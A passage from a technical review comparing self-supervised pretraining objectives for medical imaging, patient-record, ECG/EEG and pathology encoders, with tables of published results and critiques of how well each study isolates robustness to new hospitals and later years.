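*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of methods, but it includes no reconstruction methods. It compares eight joint embedding methods: SimCLR, DINO, BYOL, ReSSL, MoCo v3, NNCLR, VICReg and Barlow Twins. Each was tested with both a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on 11 datasets of small images, including colon tissue, skin lesions, retinas, blood cells and organs in CT scans.

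They measured what they call generalizability by pretraining an encoder on one dataset, freezing it and training a linear classifier on each of the other ten. The score is the percentage of accuracy lost compared with pretraining on the target dataset. Averaging their published figures over the 11 pretraining datasets gives a loss of about 10 per cent for SimCLR and MoCo v3, and about 14 per cent for Barlow Twins, NNCLR and ReSSL. Much of the difference comes from a few datasets. After pretraining on breast ultrasound, for instance, SimCLR lost 13 per cent and ReSSL 43 per cent.

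These figures measure transfer between tasks, and often between types of image, rather than between hospitals. For example, a blood-cell classifier may use an encoder pretrained on retinal images, but it is then trained on labelled blood-cell images and tested on others from the same hospital. The ranking also depended on the starting weights. DINO and BYOL were among the weakest methods when trained from scratch, but when they started from ImageNet weights they became competitive on the datasets they were pretrained on.

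Ivezić and colleagues came closer to testing a change of institution when they had models distinguish the same two types of lung cancer in two slide collections. DINOv3 had an AUROC of 91.4 per cent on one collection and 82.9 on the other. MAE scored lower on both and dropped further, from 77.1 to 63.8. But each collection had its own classifier and labels, so the second may simply be a harder dataset.

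Bundele and colleagues' other large experiment concerns the detection of unfamiliar images. They treated one dataset as familiar and each of the remaining ten as unfamiliar, which makes 110 tests per method. For each class $c$ in the familiar data they computed the mean representation $\mu_c$, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scored a new image $x$ by its distance from the nearest class:

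$$S(x) = -\min_c \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image's representation, and a low score means the image is unlike anything in the familiar data. With the convolutional network, NNCLR and MoCo v3 best separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

Good detection of unfamiliar slides does not imply good prediction on them. Suppose a new hospital's slides are much darker than the training slides. If an encoder outputs only the tumour signal $t$, the slides would be impossible to detect as unfamiliar, but a classifier would work well on them. If it outputs $(t, s)$, the slides would be easy to detect, and a classifier that ignores $s$ would still work. If it outputs $t + 0.5s$, the slides might be detectable, but the classifier would fail. We cannot tell the last two cases apart from a detection score alone, and the first encoder would get the worst score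 even though its classifier works.

Bundele and colleagues also found that better transfer did not always come with better detection. Pretraining on three sets of CT organ images together improved transfer to other datasets but generally made detection worse. Pretraining on a more varied mixture of organ, colon tissue and chest X-ray images improved detection in nearly every case but did not generally improve transfer. SimCLR was one of the two best methods for transfer but the weakest of four detectors in a test with larger organ images, where its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.93 for MoCo v3. A hospital could use a detector to decide which images a doctor should check, but it would still need labelled cases to find out how often the model is wrong.

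## Patient records across hospitals and over time

An electronic health record is a dated list of diagnoses, test results, drugs and procedures, most of them stored as codes. Unlike a scan, which shows whatever is in front of the scanner, it contains only what staff chose to measure and write down, so two hospitals can produce different records for identical patients.

### Ordering, coding and missing data

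Suppose hospital A measures lactate, a marker of severe infection, only when doctors suspect such an infection. It tests 100 of its 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 are infected. Hospital B tests all 1,000 of its patients, and 50 are infected. A model that learned at A to predict a 40 per cent risk for any patient with a lactate result would predict that risk for every patient at B, where the true figure is 5 per cent.

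Patient records have no obvious equivalent of the random recolouring that helps image encoders ignore differences in staining. Deleting lactate results at random makes the presence of a result less informative, but it also removes values that are useful at both hospitals.

Patient records can have very large gaps. In one set of intensive-care records, sodium was missing on about 7 per cent of patient-days and arterial oxygen saturation on more than 88 per cent (Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*).

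Diagnosis coding can change abruptly, as it did in October 2015, when American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that predictions from diagnosis codes had been getting slightly worse over time and became much worse after the switch. Unlike a darker stain, which an encoder can still process as a colour, a new code is a symbol that never appeared in the encoder's training data.

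One way round this is to change the input rather than the objective. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* replaces codes with plain-language descriptions and encodes them with a general-purpose language model. The language model matched a specialised record model on 15 tasks and outperformed it on some tasks in an external test on the UK Biobank. The paper attributes these results to wider vocabulary coverage and slightly better generalisation.

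### A test at one held-out hospital

Zhang and Li's model of physiology and hospital practice implies that reconstruction retains information about both. They trained encoders on records from three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours. They compared masked pretraining, contrastive pretraining, supervised training alone and their own method, which penalises features that identify the hospital. All the encoders had the same design and about 40 million parameters. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted risks and actual frequencies, and the last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe trained to identify the site.

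| Training | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, held-out hospital | Calibration error, training → held-out | Site probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.034 → 0.061 | 78.4% |
| Contrastive | 0.858 | 0.806 | 0.036 → 0.066 | Not reported |
| Supervised | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.031 → 0.055 | 72.1% |
| Invariance method | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.027 → 0.039 | 39.7% |

The first three models lost almost the same amount at the new hospital: 0.049 for masked pretraining, 0.052 for contrastive pretraining and 0.046 for supervised training. Masked pretraining was 0.006 ahead of contrastive pretraining there, but it had already been 0.003 ahead at the training hospitals. Neither did better than supervised training at the new hospital or the training hospitals, although masked pretraining used more data.

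Differences this small need error estimates, but Zhang and Li report single values without repeated runs or confidence intervals. They also do not name the hospitals or state how many patients each one contributed. If the held-out hospital had supplied 5,000 patients, 500 of whom had the outcome, an AUROC of 0.81 would have a standard error of about 0.012, twice the gap between masked and contrastive pretraining. Testing both models on the same patients cancels part of this error, but a second training run could also change either result.

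The invariance method's lead over supervised training is larger, at 0.023, and more than half of it remained when Zhang and Li removed either of the method's two penalties (0.831 and 0.834). But every figure comes from the same held-out hospital. Holding out each of the four hospitals in turn would have shown whether the ranking depends on which one is held out.

The contrastive result is especially hard to interpret because Zhang and Li cite SimCLR but do not explain how they altered a patient's record to make two views. On photographs, SimCLR's accuracy depended heavily on how the images were altered.

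The site probe also does not show which objective encodes more information about the hospital, because the results include no contrastive model. Zhang and Li probed the masked encoder after fine-tuning, so the probe's 78.4 per cent accuracy does not measure the effect of pretraining alone. Some of that accuracy may come from differences between the hospitals' patients. The chance level is unclear, because Zhang and Li do not specify whether the probe chose among three hospitals or four.

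The experiment is reasonable evidence that neither kind of pretraining protected much against a change of hospital on these records. It is too imprecise to rank masked against contrastive pretraining, and it did not include self-distillation. No published study appears to compare all three objectives on the same records at a held-out hospital.

Even comparisons of pretraining methods within one hospital are recent. Mataraso, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models* that no studies had directly compared different approaches. They used Stanford records to compare masked and supervised pretraining. They pretrained on 405,679 patients prescribed blood-pressure drugs, then fine-tuned on 5,525 patients who had received doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart.

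| Pretraining | AUROC, cardiac events | AUROC, death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Masked | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Supervised, on cardiac events | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Masked pretraining slightly improved prediction of both outcomes. Supervised pretraining improved prediction of the outcome it targeted much more, but slightly harmed prediction of the other. The patient mix changed from one group to the other, but coding and ordering habits were still those of a single centre.

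Reconstruction and contrastive learning may also work better together. *LLM4EHR* (2026) reports that removing reconstruction from its combined loss made results significantly worse on all four of its tasks. Those tests used only MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital records, so they do not measure transfer either.

### Masking a record that is already incomplete

A masked autoencoder for images hides patches whose true values it knows. In a record, many entries have no true value because nobody took the measurement. Xiang and colleagues built a dual-masked autoencoder, AID-MAE, that treats the two kinds of gap differently. It hides a random 25 per cent of the recorded values and gives the encoder only the rest. The loss is

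$$L = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

where $V$ is the set of recorded values that the encoder receives and $A$ is the set of recorded values that training hides. Measurements that nobody took appear in neither sum, so the loss does not directly reward the model for predicting which tests a doctor will order. However, the encoder also receives the position of each recorded value, so it can still infer the pattern of testing.

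Xiang and colleagues pretrained AID-MAE on 92,938 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and transferred it to the PhysioNet Challenge 2012 dataset, which has fewer variables and no data on drugs that raise blood pressure. They mainly compared it with DuETT, another masked model, which fills gaps with zeros and marks them as missing. The table gives AUROC in per cent on the 2012 data.

| Model | Death | Kidney injury |
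|---|---|---|
| DuETT from MIMIC-IV, linear probe | 70.9 | 66.2 |
| AID-MAE from MIMIC-IV, linear probe | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| Logistic regression on the raw data | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| DuETT from MIMIC-IV, fine-tuned | 77.8 | 76.4 |
| AID-MAE from MIMIC-IV, fine-tuned | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| AID-MAE pretrained on the 2012 data, fine-tuned | 78.2 | 77.3 |
| Same network without pretraining | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Boosted decision trees | 76.9 | 77.1 |

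Pretraining on MIMIC-IV worked about as well as pretraining on the target dataset. AID-MAE's frozen features beat DuETT's by 2.2 and 3.5 points, but compared with raw data they were barely better for predicting death and 5 points worse for kidney injury. Kidney injury is defined by one blood test, creatinine, and a compressed representation may lose precision in a value that a simple model can use directly. After fine-tuning, AID-MAE was no better than decision trees at predicting kidney injury.

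This tests transfer between datasets rather than hospitals. Xiang and colleagues describe the 2012 patients as a different population but do not show that they came from a different institution, and every classifier was trained on labels from the 2012 data. Both pretrained models use masking, so the result is evidence about how to handle missing values, not about whether masking transfers better than contrastive learning or self-distillation.

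### Next-event prediction

Many record models use none of the three objectives. As Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, explain, they treat a patient's history as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one. If $x_t$ is the event at position $t$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Like masked reconstruction, this objective predicts the data themselves, but the model uses only earlier events, while a masked model can also use later ones. It does not compare representations of two views, so it is not a joint embedding method. Contrastive predictive coding also predicts forwards in time, but it does so by picking the representation of the true future from a set of candidates.

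The next event in a record is often a test order or a billing code, so a model trained to predict it can lower its loss by learning a hospital's routines, much as a masked model can. Nobody seems to have measured whether it learns more of these routines than a masked or contrastive model would.

*One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison, though it tests only event-prediction losses. It compares them with the same encoder and the same way of turning records into tokens, on MIMIC-IV and on records from Columbia. Predicting an event's time and value, as well as which event it is, improved results on most tasks.

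How developers feed records to the model can also affect its predictions. The usual procedure joins all patients' histories into one long stream and samples sequences from it, which gives patients with long histories more influence. Placidi and colleagues improved predictions by changing only how they composed the sequences. In data pooled from several hospitals, the usual procedure would presumably also give more influence to hospitals that record more events per patient.

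### Later years

The main tests of pretraining over time date from 2022 and 2023. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained a transformer on Stanford records from 2009 to 2012 to predict the next day's codes. They froze the transformer, fitted logistic regressions to its features using patients from the same years, and tested the regressions on patients admitted up to 2021. The baseline was logistic regression on features that marked which codes and abnormal results each record contained. The table shows the percentage loss of AUROC relative to 2009–2012.

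| Task | Later period | Pretrained features | Simple features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of a week or more | Mean over later years | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3 | 4.4 |

Pretraining slowed the decline on two tasks and was associated with a faster decline on readmission. The pretrained features gave a higher AUROC than the simple ones in both early and late years on every task except readmission. Calibration results were mixed, which matters to a hospital that acts on the predicted risk and not just on the ranking of patients.

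To check that the gain came from pretraining and not from the transformer, Guo and colleagues trained the same architecture on each task from scratch. The pretrained version ranked patients at least as well on all four tasks. Results also improved as the pretraining set grew from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients, but the larger sets included more recent years, so the improvement may not be due to size alone. The study is good evidence that pretraining on records can help on data from a later period. Because it tested only next-day prediction, it doesn't show which of the three objectives helps most.

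In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested two joint embedding methods, SimCLR and SwAV, on American yearbook portraits and satellite images, but not on patient records. For both datasets, they trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

| Data | Training years | Test years | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 1930–1969 | From 1970 | 79.5% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
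| Satellite images | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 54.1% | 44.8% | 44.9% |

Neither method beat supervised training. Their lower scores on satellite images could come from weaker features in general as well as from poorer transfer to later years. The two methods scored nearly the same, so the results give no reason to prefer negatives to balanced clusters. The benchmark did not include a masked model.

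Yao and colleagues tested other approaches on patient records and found steep declines in performance. A supervised model trained on MIMIC-IV admissions from 2008 to 2013 predicted death with an AUROC of 90.9 per cent on patients from those years and 72.9 per cent on later ones, though the second figure varied by about 9 points between runs. At Stanford, Guo and colleagues found that their baseline clearly degraded only for long stays and intensive care. How the two groups represented records may explain part of the difference. Yao and colleagues used little more than ICD-9 diagnosis and treatment codes, and their test years included the switch to ICD-10. Guo and colleagues used data already mapped to a common format, and their pretrained model also received the broader category above each code.

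If so, the choice of codes may matter more than the choice of objective for how well an encoder holds up over time. Testing this would require pretraining masked, contrastive and self-distilled encoders on the same early records with the same codes, then evaluating them on later years. No study since 2023 appears to have done so.

### Heart and brain recordings

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) and electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the electrical activity of the heart and brain respectively, are closer to images than to coded records because they are continuous signals. Equipment and electrode placement can still differ between hospitals. According to *TransECG-SSL* (2026), earlier ECG studies differ too much in data, encoder and augmentation to show which training objective transfers best.

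*Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) removed most of these differences by training the same small encoder with each of five objectives on the same data, up to 11 million samples, and evaluating it on 26 tasks from ten public datasets. Contrastive predictive coding did best overall, slightly ahead of JEPA, and data2vec did worst. DinoSR and HuBERT++, which predict cluster assignments, came in between.

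All the methods except contrastive predictive coding learn from a moving-average teacher. They ranged from second place to last, so having a teacher does not determine how useful the features are. Al-Masud and Strodthoff tuned data2vec less thoroughly than some competitors, and none of the five objectives reconstructs the raw signal as MAE does. The encoder's architecture mattered more than the objective. A state space model, which is designed for long sequences, beat a transformer and a convolutional network on most tasks under every objective.

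Contrastive predictive coding, the winning method, takes its negatives from the same recording as the true answer, and therefore from the same hospital, as theory recommends. This could make it less reliant on site signatures, and so more robust at a new hospital, than SimCLR, whose negatives come from other patients. This study could not test that because each task had labelled training data from its own dataset.

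In one study, encoders pretrained on about 750,000 ECGs from the Harvard-Emory database performed much like those pretrained on a similar number from MIMIC-IV. Continuing the pretraining on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset improved fine-tuned results on nearly all tasks. A hospital could do this with its own archive.

In *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?*, Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues (2026) compared masked reconstruction (MAE) with latent prediction (JEPA). They pretrained 58 models with the same encoder and data, using each method with 29 mask shapes that hid groups of neighbouring electrodes for a set length of time. They then tested each model on 12 datasets with a linear probe.

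On EEG, MAE and latent prediction both worked best with a mask that covered electrodes within 9 centimetres for two seconds, and they performed comparably with it. On photographs, by contrast, MAE usually does worse when evaluated with a linear probe. The result also doesn't support the idea that latent prediction should do better when noise is strong, as Guetschel and colleagues think it arguably is in EEG.

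A bad mask lowered JEPA's scores much more than MAE's. The gap between the best and worst normalised scores was 0.77 for JEPA and 0.32 for MAE, which agrees with Xie and Alanwar's experiments on photographs. When a mask hid every electrode at once, JEPA's scores fell as training continued. Its encoder had learned to give each electrode position a nearly constant output, so the student could match the teacher while using little of the brain signal. Standard checks for collapse did not detect this because the outputs still varied between electrodes. MAE cannot succeed this way because its target is the recorded signal.

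Eleven of the 12 datasets were not used in pretraining, but the probes were again trained on each dataset's own labels. No ECG or EEG study appears to have compared masked, contrastive and latent-prediction training by keeping the encoder and pretraining data the same and testing the resulting classifiers at an outside hospital without further training.

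## Audits of released pathology models

A hospital that wants a pathology encoder will usually download one instead of pretraining its own. To audit these encoders, researchers collect tiles of known tissue class from known hospitals, extract features with each frozen encoder, and measure whether the features group more by class or by hospital. Audits cover models in use, often many at once. But released encoders also differ in their training slides, network size and augmentations, so two of them almost never differ in the pretraining objective alone.

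### Errors when hospital and diagnosis are correlated

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, audited nine encoders on lung-cancer tiles from five sites and lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals. Linear probes identified the site of the lymph-node tiles almost perfectly and, for most encoders, that of the lung tiles with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

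The researchers then tested what happens when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis. They trained linear probes to detect tumours in lymph nodes, using 15,000 tumour tiles and 15,000 normal ones each time, with half of the total from each hospital. In the first version, half of each hospital's tiles contained tumour. In later versions, tumour tiles made up 67 per cent of one hospital's tiles and 33 per cent of the other's, then 83 and 17 per cent, and finally 100 and 0 per cent. The test set reversed this final pairing, so all its tumour tiles came from the hospital that had supplied only normal tissue in the final training set. A probe that used only the tissue would have done equally well in every version, while one that used only the hospital signature would have got every test tile wrong after training on the final version.

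The probes' accuracy fell from over 90 per cent when the training data were balanced to below 50 per cent, worse than guessing, when hospital and diagnosis were completely correlated. It had already dropped considerably with an 83/17 split, which is close to the 80/20 split in the opening example. The test is deliberately harsh, since two hospitals would hardly ever swap case mixes completely, but it confirms that probes rely on the hospital signature when it predicts the diagnosis.

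Encoders trained on more data generally had a stronger signature. But when the correlation was only partial, probes on the recent encoders UNI and Virchow were slightly more accurate and more stable than probes on Ciga, an older SimCLR encoder. Better tumour features may have compensated for the stronger signature.

De Jong and colleagues audited ten encoders on 2,000 tiles with five cancer types from five centres. On their version of the Robustness Index, where a score above 1 means that biology dominates, Virchow2 scored 1.2 and all the others scored below 1, including Virchow and UNI2-h (0.93), UNI (0.88), Phikon (0.84) and Phikon-v2 (0.74). They also tested a small contrastive model, a version of MoCo v3 trained on a single type of tissue. Logistic regression on its features identified the centre with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 to 99 per cent for the other encoders, and the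 cancer type with 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 to 83 per cent. Because the model's features were weak in general, its weak site signature is not a reason to prefer it.

### PathoROB

The two groups then collaborated on *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. The study introduced PathoROB, a benchmark of four datasets with about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. All 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits. The probes that identified the hospital with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy come from this study, as does the malignant tile that a model classified as normal because of the hospital it came from.

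The encoders still differed a good deal, scoring from 0.463 to 0.877 on the 0 to 1 version of the Robustness Index. In two-dimensional maps of the features for lymph-node tiles, Phikon-v2's features separate first by which of the two hospitals the tiles came from, whereas Virchow2's separate first into tumour and normal tissue and then by hospital.

According to BIFOLD, the best performers were larger models trained on more diverse data and models that combine images with text. It does not single out any self-supervised objective. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites the PathoROB preprint for a fairly strong correlation (0.692) between robustness and the amount of training data. However, encoders trained on more slides also tend to be larger and more recent, so the extra slides may not fully explain their robustness.

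### Ten DINOv2 encoders with very different scores

The CRoMa audit by Grisi and colleagues lists how developers trained each of its 20 encoders, which allows a closer look at the training objective. The main dataset, Camelyon, has 5,100 tiles for each combination of hospital and diagnosis. The table regroups the encoders by training method. A positive median means that biology outweighs hospital for a typical tile.

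| Training | Encoders and their median CRoMa on Camelyon |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 or a variant | Virchow2 0.20, Virchow 0.16, Midnight-12k 0.11, H-optimus-0 0.05, UNI2-h 0.04, Prov-GigaPath 0.01, UNI −0.03, Hibou-B −0.09, Phikon-v2 −0.21, Hibou-L −0.44 |
| DINO | Prost40M −0.32 |
| iBOT | Phikon −0.20 |
| DINO, then JEPA | GenBio-PathFM 0.19 |
| Self-supervised, then images with text | CONCH 0.20, CONCHv1.5 0.19, MUSK 0.04 |
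| Distilled from other pathology encoders | H0-mini 0.17, mSTAR 0.02, GPFM −0.10 |
| Not disclosed | H-optimus-1 0.08 |
| DINOv2 on photographs | DINOv2-B 0.05 |

Prov-GigaPath has a tile encoder and a second part that combines the tiles into a description of the whole slide. *A new era in computational pathology*, a survey, lists both MAE and DINOv2 for the model. The table covers only the tile encoder, which Grisi and colleagues list as DINOv2. Distillation in the table means training a new encoder to match one or more finished encoders, so the teacher is not a moving average of the student.

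The ten DINOv2 encoders include those with the lowest and highest medians in the audit, so knowing that an encoder's developers used DINOv2 barely helps predict how strongly its features are organised by hospital.

The number of pretraining slides explains part of the spread. Seven of the ten models rank in the same order by CRoMa as by slide count, from Virchow2 with 3.1 million slides to Phikon-v2 with about 58,000. The two Hibou encoders and Midnight-12k don't fit this order. Hibou-L came last despite training on more than a million slides, and Midnight-12k, trained on 12,000, came third in the group. Across all ten models, the rank correlation is only about 0.3.

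Network size separates the encoders more cleanly on Camelyon. All six DINOv2 pathology encoders with more than 600 million parameters have positive medians, and all four with 307 million or fewer have negative medians. But CONCH and H0-mini, with only 86 million parameters each, are among the five best encoders in the audit, so a small network can also be robust.

DINOv2-B, trained only on photographs, scored higher than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Pretraining on tissue can evidently strengthen the hospital signature more than the tumour signal. The higher score does not make DINOv2-B the better choice, because a nearest-neighbour classifier identified cancer type less accurately from its features (61 per cent) than from those of the pathology encoders (64 to 88 per cent) in TCGA-4x4, a second dataset with four cancer types from four centres.

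### Comparing related encoders

Some of the encoders are later versions of others or were derived from them, and comparing these related encoders holds more factors constant. The table shows how the median CRoMa changed on Camelyon, on TCGA-4x4 and on Tolkach-ESCA, which has six classes of oesophageal tissue from three centres.

| Encoders | Main known changes | Camelyon | TCGA-4x4 | Tolkach-ESCA |
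|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow → Virchow2 | Twice as many slides, adapted augmentations | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.37 → 0.35 |
| UNI → UNI2-h | Over three times as many slides, twice the parameters | −0.03 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.22 |
| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | iBOT to DINOv2, about ten times as many slides, a larger network | −0.20 → −0.21 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | A larger network, twice as many tiles | −0.09 → −0.44 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
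| H-optimus-0 → H0-mini | Distillation into a much smaller network | 0.05 → 0.17 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.23 → 0.38 |
| UNI → CONCHv1.5 | Further training on images with captions | −0.03 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.17 → 0.39 |

In the first four pairs, more data or a larger network did not consistently help. Phikon-v2 had more data, a larger network and a newer objective than Phikon, but did slightly worse on all three datasets. Hibou-L scored very low on Camelyon, far below Hibou-B, but the two were almost equal on the other datasets. The low score may therefore reflect a particular difference between the two Dutch hospitals, whose slides differ visibly in colour, more than a general weakness compared with Hibou-B.

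Larger gains came from a further stage of training, as with H0-mini and CONCHv1.5. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports an increase in the mean PathoROB index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. An audit score applies to a particular set of released weights, and it can depend more on what the developers did after the first stage of training than on the objective they began with.

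The encoders ranked similarly on the three datasets, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two, with medians of 0.40 and 0.58. Its developers pretrained it only on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the public collection that TCGA-4x4 comes from, so overlap with the pretraining data might explain its lead there. However, it also led on Tolkach-ESCA tiles from outside TCGA, and Phikon, also pretrained only on TCGA, did poorly on both.

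GenBio-PathFM is the best hint that a different objective might help. Its developers refined a DINO-type encoder with a JEPA stage. On each of the three datasets, no other encoder had both a better median and a better average over its worst tenth of tiles. Grisi and colleagues do not credit JEPA with this, because the encoder also differs from its competitors in size and training data. The audit did not include the obvious comparison, an encoder from the same project without the JEPA stage.

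### Training with text

CONCH and Virchow2 share the highest median on Camelyon, although CONCH's developers used about 21,000 slides and Virchow2's used 3.1 million. CONCH is less dependable on difficult tiles, with an average margin of −0.20 for its worst tenth, compared with −0.11 for Virchow2. According to *A Survey on Computational Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), CONCH's developers pretrained the image encoder with iBOT and then trained it together with text using CoCa, which combines a contrastive loss between images and captions with a loss for generating the captions. CONCH's result therefore can't be attributed to contrastive learning alone.

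CONCHv1.5 allows a better test of the second stage because its image encoder started from UNI's weights. Further training on 1.26 million image–caption pairs made the hospital signal much weaker, with little or no loss of biological signal. The median margin rose on all three datasets. On TCGA-4x4, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour site probe fell from 70.7 to 48.2 per cent, while accuracy for cancer type stayed at about 81 per cent. On Camelyon, site accuracy fell from 99.9 to 91.3 per cent and tumour accuracy from 98.2 to 97.1 per cent.

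It is harder to say whether the text was responsible. The captions came with new images from research articles and educational material. These images probably came from many laboratories and were processed in different ways, so they alone could have weakened the site signature. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to continue UNI's training on the same images without the captions. H0-mini also shows that a second stage of training can improve the margin without text.

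In tests on photographs, Ramos and colleagues found that image–text encoders generally kept more traces of the camera than self-supervised ones did, although in theory captions should help an encoder discard traces of the scanner. The two CONCH encoders may have avoided this problem because they started from self-supervised encoders, whose training usually includes strong augmentation, but nobody appears to have tested that explanation.

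Training with text does not by itself make an encoder robust across institutions. MUSK's developers pretrained its image and text encoders separately by masked modelling and then aligned them with CoCa, but MUSK scored well below both CONCH encoders on all three datasets. Grisi and colleagues also audited four slide-level encoders on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. PRISM and TITAN both used text in training, but PRISM's median was 0.26 and TITAN's was −0.30.

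CONCH's success may be due to the diversity of its small training set rather than to the captions. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* found CONCH about as accurate as Virchow2 on diagnostic and prognostic tasks. Across encoders, accuracy on tasks about tissue structure was correlated with the variety of organs in the pretraining data (r = 0.74), whereas most correlations with dataset size were not statistically significant. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether diverse data make an encoder less dependent on site.

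### Objectives missing from the audits

The audits can't rank the three objectives, because contrastive learning and masked reconstruction are nearly absent from them. The CRoMa audit contains no encoder trained purely by contrasting images or purely by masked reconstruction. MUSK comes closest to pure masked reconstruction, but only in its first stage. iBOT, the method used to train Phikon, also masks patches but does not reconstruct pixels.

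The 2024 audit by Kömen and colleagues is the best source on contrastive encoders. Its three contrastive encoders are Ciga, RetCCL and CTransPath, which uses a variant of MoCo v3. They are older and smaller than the three DINOv2 encoders, with 11 to 28 million parameters compared with 303 million to 1.1 billion. Any difference between the two groups could come from size or training data.

Even so, one of their experiments suggests that the type of objective is a poor guide to how a model encodes site. They kept only the few directions in which the features varied most and used nearest neighbours to predict which site each lung tile came from. For Phikon and UNI, ten directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full features. CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30, so their site information was less concentrated. In this respect Virchow was closer to CTransPath, a contrastive encoder, than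 to UNI, which was trained with DINOv2 as Virchow was.

*A new era in computational pathology* lists a Mount Sinai project that used both MAE and DINO on 423,600 slides, and it notes that UNI's developers trained a MoCo v3 version for comparison. Auditing these encoders would come much closer to isolating the effect of the training objective, although the Mount Sinai project used networks of two sizes.

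### Altered tiles and single slides

Another way to audit an encoder is to alter the tiles deliberately. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested 12 pathology encoders and two ordinary convolutional networks with 11 kinds of alteration, such as noise, blur, rotation and changes of stain. They trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder. For each kind of alteration, they searched within a set limit for the version that harmed the probe's performance most. They repeated this with increasing limits and averaged the probe's AUROC.

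EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon-v2 performed best, and the Hibou encoders, Phikon and the convolutional networks performed worst. The results for Virchow2 and Hibou agree with the CRoMa audit, but Phikon-v2 ranked only 18th of 20 on Camelyon there. The two tests measure different things. If a darker stain moves every tile's embedding in a direction that the probe does not use, a tile's nearest neighbours may change while its predicted diagnosis does not. The average also includes accuracy on almost unaltered tiles and under alterations such as rotation, which have little to do with differences between hospitals.

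Gains from larger networks levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters, and the billion-parameter encoders were no more robust than the mid-sized ones. This agrees with Virchow2's lead over larger DINOv2 encoders on Camelyon. The benchmark included no image–text encoder, so it provides no new evidence on captions.

Yajnik and colleagues also grouped tiles with similar features and held out whole groups for testing. Compared with a random split, AUROC fell by an average of 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another. The groups may differ in tissue as well as stain, so these drops are not reliable estimates of the effect of a new hospital.

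Staining and scanning tissue in different ways tests models more realistically than altering images on a computer. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven models this way on soft-tissue tumours. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. In the prostate audit, however, TITAN's features were organised mainly by hospital. A classifier trained on examples of the variation may learn to ignore such differences, even if they account for most of the distance between samples.

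All nine prostate slides in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* come from one hospital, so it measures the signature of an individual slide, not of an institution. Its developers trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on eight slides to grade tissue and tested them on the ninth. Accuracy was 47.7 per cent with Phikon, which was trained with iBOT, and 47.2 per cent with Phikon-v2, which was trained with DINOv2. The developers describe this as a controlled comparison of the two objectives, but Phikon-v2 is also more than three times as large and learned from more than ten times as many tiles, so the comparison does not isolate the objective. With only nine slides, a difference of half a point is also negligible.

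The benchmark mainly suggests that encoders should not be judged by their signature alone. Slides were easiest to identify with HistoEncoder, which specialises in prostate tissue (90.3 per cent), but it also had the highest accuracy on new slides (59.7 per cent). It received larger tiles than the other encoders, which may have helped with both. Virchow2's nearest neighbours came from the same slide least often, yet its accuracy on new slides was 47.2 per cent, tied with Phikon-v2 for the lowest.

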